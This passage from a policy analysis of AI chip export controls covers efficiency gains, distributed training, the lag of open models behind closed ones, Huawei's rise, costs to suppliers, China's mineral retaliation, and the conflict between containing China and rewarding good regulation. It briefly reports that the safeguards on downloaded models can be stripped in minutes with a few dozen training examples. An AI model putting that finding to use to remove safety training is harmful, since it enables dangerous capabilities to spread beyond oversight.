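| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 150 |

If suppliers cut off a state that already has 4,000 H100s, it would at first need about two years to train this model. If the compute required falls threefold each year, then two years later it could train the same model in 80 days without buying more chips. China is already past this point in theory, since Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to enough H100s for 27 such runs at once. In practice, weak software, slow memory and competition for chips between Chinese developers reduce that number.

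Efficiency does much less to close the gap at the frontier. Suppose one state can train with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and another with 10<sup>25</sup>. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years the second state can match what once took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But the first can do what would have taken 9 × 10<sup>27</sup>, so it still has a hundredfold advantage, and a larger one if it alone can buy new chips.

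This assumes that both states know the same methods and benefit equally from them. A leading developer may keep its methods secret, and large clusters may gain more from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a change in model design whose advantage grows with compute.

A government that wants its companies to compete at the frontier will keep needing imported chips, so the threat to withhold them will remain effective. But a government that only wants a model good enough to help engineer a pathogen needs fewer chips every year. An allied regime could therefore keep its bargaining power over states with frontier ambitions long after it could no longer stop states from acquiring a particular dangerous capability.

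### Training across several sites

Splitting a training run between sites makes it harder to detect, because each site draws less power, but does not reduce the number of chips it needs. If an owner divided the 25-megawatt cluster of 20,000 H100s described earlier between ten sites, each would draw about 2.5 megawatts.

Developers usually keep chips together because the chips exchange data constantly during training. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) describes a method in which groups of chips work separately and combine their results only occasionally, which cut communication about 500-fold in tests on small models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. That run used roughly 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold.

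Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, but it owned the sites and the fast network between them. A state hiding chips from inspectors would probably have slower connections, and the small experiments are weak evidence that it could train a frontier model over those connections.

### Openly released models

Chip controls cannot stop people from downloading open models, so it matters how far those models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models matched the best closed ones about three months later on average. Its 2024 study put the lag at about a year but used different measures, so the lag may not have shrunk that much.

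Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AISI that this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples. If a closed model gained a dangerous capability in January and an open model matched it in April, every state outside the regime would then have that capability, whatever chips it had.

Training an open model still takes a lot of chips. A regime could therefore slow the spread of dangerous open models if all the states with large clusters required testing before release. This would be difficult without China, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

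### Why states keep needing chips

A state that stops buying chips falls behind quickly. Suppose it holds 1% of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Nvidia's output for 2026 adds 23 million. If the state gets none of them, its share falls to 0.4% within a year, before counting other companies' chips.

Running models for many users also takes chips, and here too efficiency gains reduce the number needed. The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes. So far, demand has more than kept up. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier.

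Chinese developers have said they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge partly to using less training compute than its leading competitors. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

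Those difficulties may not last. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and has released tools that make them easier for other developers to use.

### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. According to the research firm IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000 (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). That left Nvidia with 34% of the market and Huawei with 28%.

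The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese companies to hold 88% of China's AI chip market by 2028, up from about 40% in 2025. It names tighter American controls as one reason, according to HK01's *瑞銀看高本土算力生態 料2028年國產AI晶片市佔88% 出貨增六倍* (in Chinese). The extra sales give Huawei money to invest. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

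The controls may also help Huawei improve its software. Developers who cannot get Nvidia chips move work to Huawei's Ascend chips and report the faults they find. Huawei can then fix those faults, which makes its chips more attractive to other developers. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could do the same but says the process is still at an early stage.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted to replace American chips anyway. They can point out that loosening the controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 did not restore China's dependence on the company. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, but China restricted imports to favour domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

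Earlier controls may have caused that refusal, however. ServerNews dates Beijing's emergency push for domestic chips to 2025, after the United States blocked the less powerful H20. Xu now advertises Huawei's chips as slower than imported ones but certain to arrive. A buyer who has lost its supply once has good reason to choose the slower chips, even after the original supplier offers to sell again.

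*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a stronger case for the controls, based on what China can produce. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC at an older manufacturing process. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the article projects that Huawei's computing output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

Both sides can be right, because Huawei can win most of the Chinese market while China falls further behind in total computing power. Refusing to sell chips probably increases demand for Chinese ones, while refusing to sell chipmaking equipment and memory limits how many China can make. The limit on production looks like the larger effect until about 2030. After that, the experience and revenue that Chinese companies are gaining now could matter more.

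Most importing states could not respond as China has, because they have no comparable chip industry to build on. The danger for suppliers is that Huawei will eventually have enough chips to sell to these states.

### What suppliers lose

Nvidia has lost little from ending its licensed sales to China. It earned $2.4 billion from them in its last quarter, only about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia had also booked a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026) (in Romanian).

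The November rule on rented computing could cost more. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10% to 14% of what Nvidia would earn in a year at its current rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips.

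If Kress is right, an embargo costs Nvidia little during a shortage, since it can sell the same chips to someone else. Once supply catches up, Nvidia loses a sale each time it has to turn away an embargoed buyer. Governments might therefore find a chip agreement easiest to form during a shortage and hardest to maintain afterwards. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, complained that the controls had already given Huawei a Chinese market worth $50 billion.

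Dutch and Japanese companies mainly sell equipment. The customs figures cited earlier imply that China was importing about $17 billion of it a year in mid-2022. The 2023 controls put only part of this trade at risk, but the MATCH Act would extend the restrictions to more machines and to servicing. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix have lost Chinese buyers for their HBM and also run memory factories in China that depend on foreign equipment.

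Park argues that the United States must acknowledge these uneven costs and offset them if it wants allies to stay. It could share revenue, buy more from allied firms or help pay for new factories. A safety regime would need similar payments, because its embargo would also hurt the suppliers with the most customers in uncertified states.

### Retaliation through minerals

China can also retaliate by withholding materials. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new US controls on chips and equipment. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths during a tariff dispute. The International Energy Agency estimates that China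 refines about 90% of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets.

China has suspended the mineral ban until 27 January 2027. Its pause on the newer rare earth controls ends on 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. China extended each suspension by two months, so it can soon threaten to reimpose the restrictions. General licensing requirements and the ban on sales to American military users remain in force. After the November chip rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them.

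Allied suppliers face the same risk. Allen and Goldston (2025) report in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that were considering joining the American controls. Few other importers could damage suppliers as much as China could, so an embargo on a small country with a weak AI regulator would harm suppliers much less than one on China, unless China retaliated on that country's behalf.

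### Containing a rival and rewarding good regulation

The United States uses chip controls mainly to hold back China. A safety regime would use them to reward governments for regulating AI well. These aims conflict because containment means refusing China chips however it regulates AI, while a reward works only if regulating well would give China access to them.

Containment also weakens friendly countries' incentive to regulate well. The United States wants them to buy American chips instead of Huawei's, so it may approve their purchases even if they regulate badly. Under the earlier formula for leverage, they would then gain little by regulating well.

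American policy already shows signs of this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended selling H200s to China by saying it would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express. The same argument would apply to almost any friendly country with a weak regulator. President Trump had allowed the H200 sales after meeting Xi, and Washington got no commitment on AI safety in return.

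Containment can also make the safety standard look like a pretext. A government that loses chips after a failed audit may suspect that it was really punished for trading with China, and may look for Chinese suppliers instead of fixing its regulator.

Suppliers could reduce the conflict by separating the two policies. They would publish a short list of countries they refuse to supply on security grounds, apply the safety standard to everyone else, and firmly promise chips to those that pass. Countries not on the list would then know that reform would get them chips. However, suppliers would give up on using chips to influence regulation in China, where some of the most capable developers work.

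### The case for layered controls

The London think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that governments should stop treating chips as a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling weakens the controls and better algorithms reduce the need for hardware. It adds that countries also compete over how widely they use AI, and that smaller models trained on ordinary chips can be valuable in that competition.

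Chatham House would keep export controls and add others, so that someone who evaded one would still face another. Governments would set compute thresholds for training, check who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and control which queries people can run and at what scale.

Its main example, DeepSeek, supports the argument less well than it seems to. Allen and Goldston point out that DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia H800s, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. R1's success is therefore better evidence of a gap in the first controls than of how well a developer can do without American chips. DeepSeek's later trouble with Huawei's hardware is evidence against the argument. The forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia also weaken the claim that hardware no longer matters much, though they do not affect the point about smaller models.

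The added layers are also less independent than they look. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own chips avoids both the cloud check and the limits on queries. Cloud checks also depend on chip controls, because customers who can easily buy the hardware have less reason to rent from a provider that screens them. Three layers that each stopped half of all evaders would let through only one in eight if they failed independently, but more would get through if the layers tended to fail together.

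Chatham House acknowledges that layers work only if allied countries adopt them together, and that American and Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure. It recommends that like-minded states diversify so that no single government controls every layer, which would protect them from sudden changes in American policy. But if some of these states became chip suppliers, more governments would have to agree to an embargo. If the three other suppliers in the earlier example became six, the chance that all of them refused a sale would fall from 73% to 53%.
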